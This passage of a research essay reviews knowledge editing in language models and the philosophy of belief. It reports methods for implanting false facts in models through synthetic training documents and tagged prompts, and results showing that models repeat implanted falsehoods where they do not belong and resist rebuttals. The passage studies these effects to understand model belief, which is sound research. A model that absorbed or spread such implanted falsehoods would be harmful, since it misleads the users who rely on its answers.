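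The researchers gave AlphaEdit the separate claims from the description and it still failed, which also suggests that inserting many connected claims is not enough. Inserting several rewordings of each claim did not reliably help either. But the comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it works best with short subjects and objects. Many of the claims were too complicated for that format, and shortening them removed the context that connected them.

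The size of the weight change does not seem to explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues trained the model with adapters, small corrections added to its weight matrices. They usually limited each correction to rank 64, but rank 1 also worked well when they trained for ten passes over the documents instead of one. A rank-one correction has the same mathematical form as a ROME edit, although adapters normally change many matrices. The correction's complexity probably matters less than what it is trained to do.

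A proper control would keep certain consequences out of every training document and then test whether the model could work them out. Slocum and colleagues did not run this test, but they found that claims learned from English documents carried over fully to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This rules out simple repetition of English sentences, but it doesn't test whether the model can work out consequences, because the translated claims are the same claims it was taught. Balesni and colleagues came closer with two-hop questions that combined one new fact with one old one, and Llama 3 8B could answer only a minority of those directly.

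Training on documents does not always affect behaviour, either. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the sentiment the models expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks. The documents aimed to shift opinions on broad subjects, and such opinions may be harder to apply to a task than a fact such as an oven temperature.

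### Facts that no training document mentioned

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) avoids the problem of supplied consequences in a different way. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about many false facts. Before each document, they put a short statement of its fact inside a special tag. They then tested the model as an ordinary chatbot, with a new false fact in the tag. No training document was about the test facts, so the model could not have learned their consequences from the documents.

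They wanted the model to treat the new fact as its own knowledge, so they counted an answer as a failure if it cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief in new facts rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

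In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model subtracted 1995 from 2023 and answered 28. It wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the founding date. On causal questions and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained on thousands of documents about the tested fact, except when the fact was set after the training cutoff.

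The original model was easier to talk out of a new fact than the trained model. In a test with 80 facts, it still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals in 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the trained model. Models trained separately on each fact held on to it even more often. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, also followed the new facts about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of its answers did so without citing the prompt, so it seems to have learned mainly to obey the tag.

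Sutradhar and Roger checked the activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into the words they point towards. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the lens's top ten words at the end of the tag. The original model averaged 0.534 such words with false facts and 0.007 with true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so there was hardly any sign in the lens's output that it was marking the new facts as false.

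But the training also made the model less responsive to falsehoods elsewhere. The average for a separate set of false statements, placed in the prompt without the tag, fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Some of the apparent belief may therefore come from a general loss of scepticism about the prompt's contents.

The study shows that a model can learn to use stated facts as background knowledge, including facts it has never trained on. It does not show that a fact stored in the weights would be equally useful, because the new fact stays in the prompt throughout. The same was true of the in-context editing that had already done better than weight editing on RippleEdits.

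### What else the documents change

Document training also led Slocum and colleagues' models to sometimes bring up an implanted fact where it did not belong. One model was taught the false fact that government advisers had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model worked Relyvrio into the plot. This happened much less often, but still occurred, when the training included the added web pages and markers.

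Sutradhar and Roger found a broader change when they asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including a made-up mineral called orrenite and a made-up river called the Ondari. The original Qwen3-8B gave the made-up things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. That average rose to 0.343 in models trained on documents about a single false fact, and to 0.116 in their one model trained on many tagged facts. All the models remained confident that real things were real.

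This spillover has no obvious connection to the content of the implanted fact. The documents are full of invented researchers and institutions presented as real, and the models may have become more willing to accept unfamiliar names in general. Slocum and colleagues' recipe might cause less spillover because it adds ordinary web pages to the training data, which Sutradhar and Roger do not report doing for the single-fact models. Researchers need comparison models trained on other text to separate the effect of a particular claim from the effect of training on falsehoods. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* used this design, with three comparison datasets that differed in how truthful they were.

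### Training an editor on consequences

Another approach is to train the editing method itself to produce the right consequences. *PropMEND* does this by extending the learned optimizer MEND. Its network *g* turns the ordinary gradient for a new fact into a different weight change:

*W̃* = *W* + *g*(∇*L*(*f*)),

where *f* is the text of the new fact and *L* is the usual training loss. The researchers train *g* so that the edited model answers questions about the fact's consequences. If these questions are *q*₁, …, *q*ₚ and their answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₚ, the main part of what they minimize is

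−(1/*P*) Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ, *W̃*).

A second term discourages changes to answers about unrelated subjects. After this training, the editor receives only the text of a new fact and has to produce an edit that makes the model's answers reflect the fact's consequences too.

A model with one billion parameters scored 9.2 per cent on RippleEdits questions whose answers did not appear in the edited fact. Editing with MEMIT raised the score to 12.7 per cent, and PropMEND raised it to 22.4 per cent. Stating the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4 per cent. Many of these questions depended on obscure facts that such a small model probably did not have, so the researchers built a new dataset around well-known subjects such as places and people.

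Each new fact in this dataset is a short story about an invented person or company. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model must then name the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. It cannot find the answer in the story, but it normally knows that the United States uses the dollar. Some test questions used real subjects or relations that had not appeared in the editor's training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters:

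| Test questions | No edit | MEMIT | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Story in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and relations | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
| New subjects | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

On familiar subjects and relations, PropMEND did as well as putting the story in the prompt. Most of this success came from training on consequences. When the researchers trained a smaller version of the editor on paraphrases of the fact instead, its score on familiar questions fell from 56.7 to 10.6 per cent.

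On new relations, the edited model answered only a third of the combined questions, although it still answered 84.8 per cent of the corresponding direct questions, such as which currency the United States uses. If the edit had stored Jacobson's birthplace in a generally usable form, the model should have been able to combine it with most of these facts, even though the editor had not been trained on those relations. When the story was in the prompt, the same model answered 58.6 per cent of the combined questions, so lack of reasoning ability explains only part of the shortfall.

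The larger editor's results make a general solution look even less likely. It had 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it edited, and trained on 30,000 stories instead of 4,000. Its score on familiar questions rose to 98.5 per cent, but its score barely changed when both the subject and the relation were new. The editor may have learned the usual answers for each familiar subject. When it processed a story that mentioned the United States, it could then have attached "dollar" and "English" to Jacobson along with the country, and the edited model would answer correctly without combining any facts.

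## Which changes should follow an edit, and do people make them?

A ripple test marks a model wrong when its answers differ from what the testers think should follow from the edit. No one would dispute that if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy. Other consequences depend on what else is true, and reasonable people could disagree about them. People also miss consequences of what they learn, so it matters which of a model's mistakes a person might also make.

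### Messi's new team

Cohen and colleagues introduce ripple effects with an edit that moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. They suggest that the edit might also change the league he plays in and his country of residence. The league is easier to infer than the country, because footballers play in their club's league and Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer. A model that has both facts should stop placing Messi in the French league.

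His country of residence is less straightforward. Suppose a model holds four claims:

1. Messi plays for Inter Miami.
2. Inter Miami is in the United States.
3. Footballers live in the country where their club is.
4. Messi lives in France.

If he lives in only one country, these can't all be true. The edit established the first claim, but the model could restore consistency by giving up any of the other three. Messi may have moved house, he may be an exception to the rule, or the club may have moved to France. Most people would conclude that he has moved, because they know that footballers train with their clubs most days and that the Atlantic is too wide to commute across. The sensible answer would be different with other background beliefs. If the edit had sent Messi to Monaco, he would still be in the French league, because Monaco's club plays in it, and he could easily live on either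 side of the border.

So the new league is nearly certain, while the new country of residence is only very likely. Even the league is certain only if we hold other beliefs fixed, since we could consistently, though implausibly, conclude that Inter Miami had joined the French league.

### The web of belief

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that new evidence never tests a belief alone, because we can always keep that belief by changing others. In *The Web of Belief* (1970), Quine and Joseph Ullian compared a person's beliefs to a web. Beliefs near the centre are harder to overturn than those at the edge, but a person could give up any of them. A belief about where Messi lives is near the edge. Someone who came to believe that Inter Miami was in France would change many more beliefs, about its stadium, opponents and fans.

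Quine's holism differs from storage holism. It is a claim about which beliefs a person has reason to change, and it would hold even for someone who stored each belief separately.

Logicians have tried to turn the idea into rules. The best-known system is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set *K* of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. Revising *K* by a new sentence φ produces a new set, *K* ∗ φ. If φ is consistent with *K*, the person adds φ and everything that then follows. If φ contradicts *K*, the person must also give up some of the sentences in *K*. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) gives the guiding principle, which is to modify *K* "as little as possible".

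But this principle doesn't tell us what counts as a small change. Giving up claim 2, 3 or 4 removes just one sentence from the list, so to choose between them we need to rank how much each belief matters. Philosophers have not agreed on how to do that.

A set of beliefs that includes everything that follows from it is also an idealization, because it is infinite. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a more practical alternative called a belief base, a limited stock of beliefs from which a person can derive others. The difference matters for ripple effects. Suppose someone believes that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain and that this club is in the French league. If they hold only these two beliefs and give up the first, they lose their reason for thinking that Messi plays in the French league. But if they also read in a newspaper that he plays in that league, they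 have a separate reason, and the belief can survive until they notice the conflict. Much of what follows from a well-known fact also appears separately in a language model's training text, and an edit to the fact does not change those other sentences.

### What an edit leaves out

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems with treating edits as a form of belief revision, several of which concern which other changes should follow an edit.

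Some new facts leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Edits that only deny something are especially likely to leave such gaps. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, a tester has no obvious answer for where the prime minister lives instead.

The right conclusion can also depend on what the model already believes. Suppose every raven you have seen is black, and you have observed every object in the world but one. Learning that the last object is a green apple would prove that all ravens are black. If billions of objects were still unobserved, the apple would be almost no evidence. Testers therefore need to know a model's background beliefs before judging its conclusions, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had checked them.

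Edits also come without context. "The Space Needle is in London" leaves out who is making the claim and how the tower got there. If someone moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it was still built for the Paris exhibition of 1889, but if it has always been in Rome, it probably wasn't. An edit that only replaces "Paris" with "Rome" is consistent with both histories.

These difficulties are greatest for beliefs near the centre of the web. If a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Editing such beliefs would be the hardest test of a method, but nobody could write down the correct answers to score it against. Slocum and colleagues partly avoided this problem when they taught a model a false law of gravity, by first describing a world in which the law was true.

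Underdetermination is a good reason to discard some test questions and to accept more than one answer to others, but it does not explain most of the failures on RippleEdits and MQuAKE. Models fail even the simplest questions. If Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's brother, for example, then Prince is Carminowe's brother, and no plausible background belief would change that.

### An ideal reader

Hase and colleagues also built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer to every question. Starting from 100,000 facts in Wikidata, they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Some properties made others more likely. For example, people's place of education affected their occupation, and their birthplace affected their citizenship. The text also contained errors, but at least six of the ten sentences for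 each fact gave the main answer. They trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on this text, and it learned more than 90 per cent of the facts.

They compared this model with an ideal reader, a statistical model that learns from the same text by counting. For a question with *m* possible answers, the ideal reader starts with one imaginary observation of each and then adds the real ones:

*P*(answer) = (1 + times observed) / (*m* + total observations).

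Suppose there are only two colleges, A and B. Eight sentences say that Green studied at A and two say B, so the probability of A is 9/12, or 0.75. The ideal reader treats an edit as extra sentences, just enough to make the new answer 95 per cent probable. To move Green to B, that takes 168 sentences, since (3 + 168)/(12 + 168) = 0.95. If 80 per cent of A's students and 10 per cent of B's become architects, the probability that Green is an architect changes

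from 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625 to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135.

The ideal reader now thinks that Green is probably not an architect, but isn't certain.

The researchers then edited the transformer with a rank-one change to its MLP layers, much like ROME. The table covers the cases in which the edit should have changed the answer to a second question about the same subject. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that matched the ideal reader's, and error is the average gap between the two sets of probabilities:

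| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A consequence for the same subject | 97 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The edited relation, another subject | 91 | 90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The second relation, another subject | 98 | 98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Every edit worked, and facts about other subjects hardly changed. But the edited model's answer about the consequence matched the ideal reader's only 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 97 per cent because the model's answer had not changed to the new right answer.

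The model was also incoherent in simpler ways. After an edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university, the model did not come to accept that the new claim "is true". Across these cases, editing widened the average gap between the probability of a fact and the probability that the fact "is true" from 0.38 to 0.53. The model's probabilities for negations and for sentences with "and" or "or" were also inconsistent, but about equally so before and after editing. The researchers suggest that a larger model might do better.

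The 1 per cent figure is weaker evidence against editing than it looks, because the ideal reader predicts a person's occupation from data about everyone who studied at the same place and gives no special weight to sentences about that person's own occupation. After the edit to Coates, its best guess about her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician. But if you had read several times that someone was a Hollywood producer, and then learned that she had gone to a different university, you would probably still think she was a producer. The ideal reader is right to switch because the generator of the artificial world draws an occupation afresh for each sentence, but in the real world a model that kept the old answer would often be right. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could choose other statistical models as the standard. Their result clearly shows that an edit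 did not spread along a statistical connection, but it does not show that a sensible person would reject the model's conclusion.

### Does a language model have to be coherent?

Comparing a model with an ideal reader assumes that the model ought to reason like one. In the companion paper *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024), four of the same five researchers asked whether such standards apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but standards of rationality don't apply to a toaster.

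Their argument depends on the idea that beliefs, unlike other ways of representing the world, are supposed to be true. If you believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant and you are not, something is wrong with your belief, but nothing is wrong if you only imagine it. A model trained only to predict text is supposed to match that text, even where the text is false, so its internal states can represent the world without being beliefs. There is also no reason for it to be coherent, because the text contradicts itself.

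This changes if developers also train the model to be truthful, for example by rewarding answers that people rate as true. Its internal states may then acquire the function of being true, and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could happen if developers choose training text for its truth or connect the model to the world through a camera. They admit that raters reward answers they believe, which aren't always true.

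The same reasoning applies to degrees of belief. They define a model's confidence in *p* by asking it "Is it the case that *p*?" and comparing the total probability of replies that agree, *A*, with the total probability of replies that disagree, *D*:

confidence in *p* = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

If 60 per cent of the probability goes to "yes" and similar replies, 20 per cent to "no" and similar replies, and the rest to evasions, the model's confidence is 0.75.

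Suppose a model has confidence 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*. We can measure its inaccuracy by adding the squares of the distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. This gives 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if *p* is true, and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it is false. With coherent confidences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, the totals are 0.405 and 0.605, so the second pair is more accurate in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent degrees of belief, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever is true, so anything that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

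On this account, many ripple failures are not failures of rationality. GPT-2 and GPT-J, which many editing experiments use, and the small transformer in the artificial world were trained only to predict text. Even a model later trained to be truthful first learned to match contradictory text, so it is hard to tell whether a contradiction in its output is a failure of coherence or an accurate copy of its data.

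Hofweber and colleagues also deny that an edit is rational revision. The model receives no evidence, and someone changes it from outside. But if standards of coherence apply to the model, they apply to whatever state the edit leaves it in. Suppose an edited model outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, that Rome is in Italy, and that the tower is in France. Coherence requires some change, but undoing the edit would be enough. A ripple test also assumes that the edited fact must stay, which the editor wants but coherence does not require.

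A language model might instead have no single set of beliefs and imitate the many people who wrote its training text. Hase and colleagues point out that it would then be unclear whose beliefs an edit changes, and an edit might fail in a new context because the model is imitating someone else.

### Mrs T

How many consequences must a person grasp to count as having a belief? Stephen Stich, who later wrote the 1990 paper with Ramsey and Garon, discussed the case of Mrs T in his 1983 chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. She was a real woman, though Stich somewhat idealizes her history. President William McKinley's assassination in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and she still often talked about it in her sixties. Then she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but not whether he was alive or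 dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Stich concludes that whether we credit someone with a belief depends partly on what else they believe. In another example, a man named Paul acquires one sentence from a far more advanced science, that hydrogen atoms are "single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers". He may say the sentence sincerely, but without the rest of the theory it hardly counts as a belief.

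Paul's case sounds like a knowledge edit, and an edited model that repeats "Rome" but can't name the tower's country resembles Mrs T, though it fails for a different reason. Stich supposes that Mrs T can still reason but has lost the beliefs she would need to reason with. If someone restored them, she could again conclude that McKinley is dead. In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues tested only questions for which the model already had the other facts it needed. The model has the surrounding knowledge that Mrs T lacks, but fails to combine the new fact with it. So our verdict about Mrs T doesn't automatically carry over to the model.

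Verdicts are also less clear in milder cases. Suppose future scientists have very different beliefs about hydrogen from ours, but agree with us that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. Most people without a philosophical theory of the matter feel that these scientists both do and don't share our belief. Stich warns that such intuitions can change with how the question is asked.

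### Limited inference and fragmented belief

People with intact memories also miss consequences. Cherniak (1983) argued that philosophers, including Quine, had relied on an idealized picture of human memory, and proposed a standard of minimal rationality in its place. A minimally rational person usually makes the obvious inferences when they matter and avoids blatant contradictions, but doesn't see everything that follows from their beliefs. The harder an inference is, the less we expect them to make it. Henry, who knows where his car keys are but keeps searching the bedroom, fails even this standard if he has plenty of time to think.

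Some ripple failures fit this standard, since models do worse on longer chains of inference. But models also fail at inferences that people find trivial. Logical generalization, for example, includes inferring that if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling. After MEMIT edits to facts about popular subjects, GPT-2 did even worse on logical generalization than on two-step questions.

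Other philosophers explain inconsistency by saying that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments. David Lewis gave the example that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. On his account, different parts of his belief system guided him in different situations, so he never used all three beliefs at once. When he noticed the inconsistency, he corrected it.

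Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity, and it relied on the law in some tasks but rejected it in others. That model looks fragmented in much this way. Edited models also seem to use old facts when answering two-hop questions, even when they no longer give those facts in answer to direct questions. But models may not resolve such conflicts as Lewis did. He changed his mind once he considered the three beliefs together, whereas the model that Slocum and colleagues encouraged to look for contradictions rarely gave up an implanted fact. Those facts came with a supporting story, though, which may have made them easier to defend.

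### Corrections that don't fully work

Psychologists have found that people keep using information after learning that it is false, which is called the continued influence effect. In the best-known experiment, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read about a warehouse fire. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) repeated it online in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. Their participants read 15 short messages. The sixth implied that oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet had contributed to the fire. For some participants, the thirteenth said that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

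In the first experiment, 78 people wrote their own answers. Those who had read the correction mentioned paint or gas less often than those who hadn't, but the correction fell far short of eliminating those answers. In a larger version with 157 people, it made no significant difference. When another 166 people divided points among possible explanations instead of writing answers, the correction clearly reduced the points they gave to paint and gas, but not to zero. Across the experiments, most people could recall the correction when asked. *You don't have to tell a story!*, a later study with a plan fixed in advance, also found a small but reliable effect.

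One explanation is that people remember the false claim but not its correction. Another is that they build a mental model of the event and are reluctant to leave a gap in it. Connor Desai and Reimers tested the second explanation by including people who never saw the original claim. These people read only that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. They blamed the fire on paint and gas about as often as people who had read both the claim and the correction. They had no reason to include the claim in their mental model of the fire, so the effect may come from recalling the words without their context. If so, some of these answers are not evidence that people still believe the claim.

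It is also unclear how much people *ought* to change their minds in such stories, since they may doubt the correction or think that paint is still a likely cause of a warehouse fire. *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2023) avoids this uncertainty by using coloured balls. A box contains one "truth ball", which is either blue or yellow, and equal numbers of blue and yellow "noise balls". Participants see a series of balls drawn, each put back before the next draw, and estimate the probability that the truth ball is blue. Sometimes they then learn that an earlier draw was a noise ball, and so gave no evidence about the truth ball's colour.

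Suppose there are two noise balls, one of each colour. A blue draw is then twice as likely if the truth ball is blue, so after two blue draws the odds that it is blue are 4 to 1. If people then learn that one of those draws was noise, the odds should return to 2 to 1. A new yellow draw would also bring them to 2 to 1, so people should respond to both in the same way. In the experiment, people changed their estimates about a third less after a retraction than after an equivalent new draw. They also took 10 per cent longer and gave more variable answers. The effect was stronger among people who seemed to understand the task better, so confusion about the rules doesn't explain it. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that information about other information is harder to use.

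The closest parallel in language models is that GPT-J, after an edit, still gave the old answer to many of the questions that needed the edited fact as the last step. Like the readers of the warehouse story, it had access to the new information but didn't always use it. The comparison is loose, though, because an edit supplies a new answer, while a correction often removes an explanation without replacing it. People usually rely less on a false claim when the correction comes with another explanation, such as arson.

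In most of the ripple failures that Cohen and colleagues read, the models abstained or gave new wrong answers, and they often lost other facts about the edited subject. Nothing in the warehouse experiments looks much like this. When Connor Desai and Reimers asked factual questions about the rest of the story, people in the first experiment who had read a correction did about as well as those who hadn't. In the other experiments, some groups that read a correction scored lower, at least partly because they struggled with the question about what had been in the closet.

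None of these studies asked people questions like those in RippleEdits. We expect that nearly everyone who knows which league Inter Miami plays in would name the right league for Messi after learning that he had joined the club. But without human scores on the same questions, we can't say how far below people the edited models fall on the harder ones.

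## Do the editing results count for or against separate beliefs?

Edited models often miss the consequences of a new fact, and they sometimes lose facts that should have stayed the same. One might conclude that these models never had separate beliefs to edit. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a language model has beliefs in the everyday sense, they are discrete states that cause other beliefs and behaviour.
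2. If a model has such states, an editor could change one of them, and the inferences that use it would change while unrelated beliefs stayed the same.
3. Edits to language models don't work like this.
4. So language models have no such states.
5. So language models have no beliefs in the everyday sense.

This is eliminativism about the beliefs of language models. It would extend to people only if human memory worked in the same way.

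There is a gap before line 4, because line 2 is about what an editor *could* do and line 3 is about the edits researchers have made so far. The conclusion follows only if no possible edit would do better, but newer methods have repeatedly done better than older ones.

Line 3 also combines spillover, which is evidence about whether beliefs are discrete, with missed consequences, which are evidence about whether beliefs cause other beliefs.

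### Discrete beliefs without discrete parts

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that folk psychology treats beliefs as discrete causes, but adds that people don't strictly lose beliefs one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. Ramsey and colleagues found no separate part of their network that represented a single proposition, and concluded that no such representation could play a causal role. Egan objects that a state spread over many parts can still be a cause. Ramsey and colleagues would have needed to show that spread-out representations have no effects, and they didn't try to.

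Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as one thing with a distinct effect. The chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry, but the gene still causes the disease. Similarly, a belief could be a distinct cause in psychology even if it corresponds to a collection of weights that looks arbitrary to an engineer.

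On this view, which Egan calls minimalism, folk psychology describes beliefs by their contents and their typical causes and effects, and leaves open how a brain or a program stores them. By age six or seven, children can explain people's behaviour in terms of their beliefs and desires, and Egan finds no evidence that they have any view about how beliefs are stored. Folk psychology could still be false. For example, if Martian scientists were moving people's limbs and mouths by remote control, those people's beliefs would not be causing their behaviour.

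Each weight in a transformer helps to store many facts. If Egan is right, this does not count against separate beliefs, and the relevant test is whether someone can change one fact without changing the others. Egan cites a simple network, built by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though it is spread across the network. ROME can do the same in principle. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons and two stored facts, the edit replaced one fact and left the other unchanged, although their keys overlapped.

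Spillover still matters on Egan's view because it concerns whether beliefs can change separately. Missed consequences also matter, because Egan attributes to folk psychology a generalization about inference: if someone believes *p*, and comes to believe that if *p* then *q*, they will, other things being equal, come to believe *q*. A model does not follow this pattern if it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and Rome in Italy, but still places the tower in France. "Other things being equal" allows for exceptions, such as Henry searching the bedroom for keys he knows are in the refrigerator. But if a stored fact hardly ever leads to the conclusions it supports, folk psychology gives us little reason to call it a belief.

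### Activation patterns and dispositions

Some critics of the 1990 paper thought that Network A did have discrete beliefs and that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for them in the wrong place. When the network processes *dogs have fur*, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces its own set of four values, which we can picture as a point in four-dimensional space. The critics suggested that this pattern of activation is the belief.

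Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last for years and that a person has many at once. The pattern for *dogs have fur* exists only while the network is processing that sentence, and the network can have only one such pattern at a time.

Another suggestion was that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but denied that they are separate in the way folk psychology requires. In folk psychology, Inspector Clouseau may conclude that the butler is lying because of what he believes about the hotel, or because of what he believes about the train. Network A's dispositions to respond to different propositions all depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues could make no sense of the idea that one disposition helped produce the network's response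 to a further proposition while another did not.

Their reply is less convincing for transformers. Network A has a single hidden layer, so it has little room to retrieve one fact and then use it to look up another. A transformer has many layers, and Gemma-3-4B seems to retrieve facts in sequence. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it seems to identify Texas first and then name the capital. It therefore makes sense to say that the stored link between Dallas and Texas helped produce the answer. For questions about countries, the model seems to have memorized the capital instead. So researchers can sometimes find out which of two routes a model took, as we could in principle with Clouseau.

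Editing also provides some evidence that these dispositions are separable. If an edit changes a model's disposition to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris but not its disposition to place the Louvre there, the two can't be the same state, even if they share weights. ROME's neighbour scores suggest that single edits can often do this for facts about different subjects. ROME is less successful with different facts about the same subject.

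### Did the model infer the old answer?

Line 2 of the argument assumes that a model's other answers depend on the edited fact. But a model may never have inferred that the Eiffel Tower is in France from the fact that it is in Paris. Its training text probably contained both statements many times.

Philosophers face a similar question about people. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, criticizes the view that believing something normally requires a stored representation with exactly that content, which is either present or absent. Suppose Cynthia believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end, and she can't have stored all of these separately. Defenders of the view reply that she stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest, which they call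 tacit beliefs. Schwitzgebel objects that there is no evidence for a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and doubts that psychologists could realistically test for one.

An edit could provide such a test in a language model. If the model derives the tower's country from its city, changing the city should change the country too. If it stores both, the country should stay the same. A model that still answers "France" may therefore have *more* discrete entries than folk psychology leads us to expect. But the test is hard to interpret because an edit can fail for other reasons. In most of the ripple failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model did not give the old answer.

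Believing something is also different from being able to work it out. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Someone who knows this rule can easily work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but Schwitzgebel thinks that most people don't believe it until they do the sum. Models that can answer a two-hop question only after writing out the intermediate step seem to be in a similar position. So if a model can't answer such a question immediately, that is weaker evidence against belief than if it also fails when it writes out its reasoning, as GPT-J usually did after its facts were edited.

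### Two readings of a missed consequence

Suppose an edited model answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but fails to place the tower in Italy. One interpretation is that "Rome" is now stored where the model keeps such facts, but a fact with so little influence is too isolated to be a belief. This seems to support eliminativism. Another is that the model already had a belief about the tower and the edit left it unchanged. The edit changed how the model completes certain sentences, while the old belief continued to guide its other answers. This interpretation undermines eliminativism.

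But both readings could be true of the same edit, because the isolated-fact reading is about the new fact and the missed-belief reading is about the old one. If the new fact is too isolated to be a belief, the edit failed to create a belief, but the model may still have beliefs it acquired in training. Supporting eliminativism requires evidence about those as well.

The best evidence for the missed-belief reading comes from GPT-J. When a two-hop question needed the edited fact as the second step, the model often gave the old answer and hardly ever the new one. The model had been able to use the original fact in this step and apparently still did after the edit, but it couldn't use the replacement the same way.

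The mismatch between tracing and editing also weakens the view that models store each fact in isolation. If ROME can change an answer by editing almost any layer, regardless of where tracing locates the fact, we can't assume that the edit replaced the old belief, although this doesn't prove that the old belief survived.

Neither reading explains the noisy errors well. We would expect the model to give the old answer if the old belief survived intact, or if the new fact was isolated and the model had stored the consequences separately. Yet most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues read were abstentions or new errors. Damage from ROME can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened when the new fact was only in the prompt. Perhaps the old and new facts sometimes conflict in a way that makes neither answer likely enough for the model to give.

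Spillover to other subjects is evidence that storage overlaps, but it doesn't favour one reading over the other. An editor who missed the old belief could easily damage other facts, like someone overwriting the wrong addresses in a word processor's memory. A holist would reply that there are no right addresses. *A Philosophy of Model Editing* (ICLR Blogposts) puts this view in a slogan: "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." But a word processor also has to run a program to display a saved sentence, and the sentence is still stored separately. The slogan would count against separate storage only if it implied that even the best possible edit must damage other facts. With a better method, a model has already absorbed 10,000 edits with little loss of general knowledge, though it still lost some facts about similar subjects.

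The best support for the isolated-fact reading comes from facts that models learned in training rather than through editing. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two newly finetuned facts only by writing out the steps, but Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine a new fact with an older one without writing them out. Some facts learned in training seem to be isolated and others don't, so it would be premature to draw one conclusion about all of a model's beliefs.

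### Maps instead of sentences

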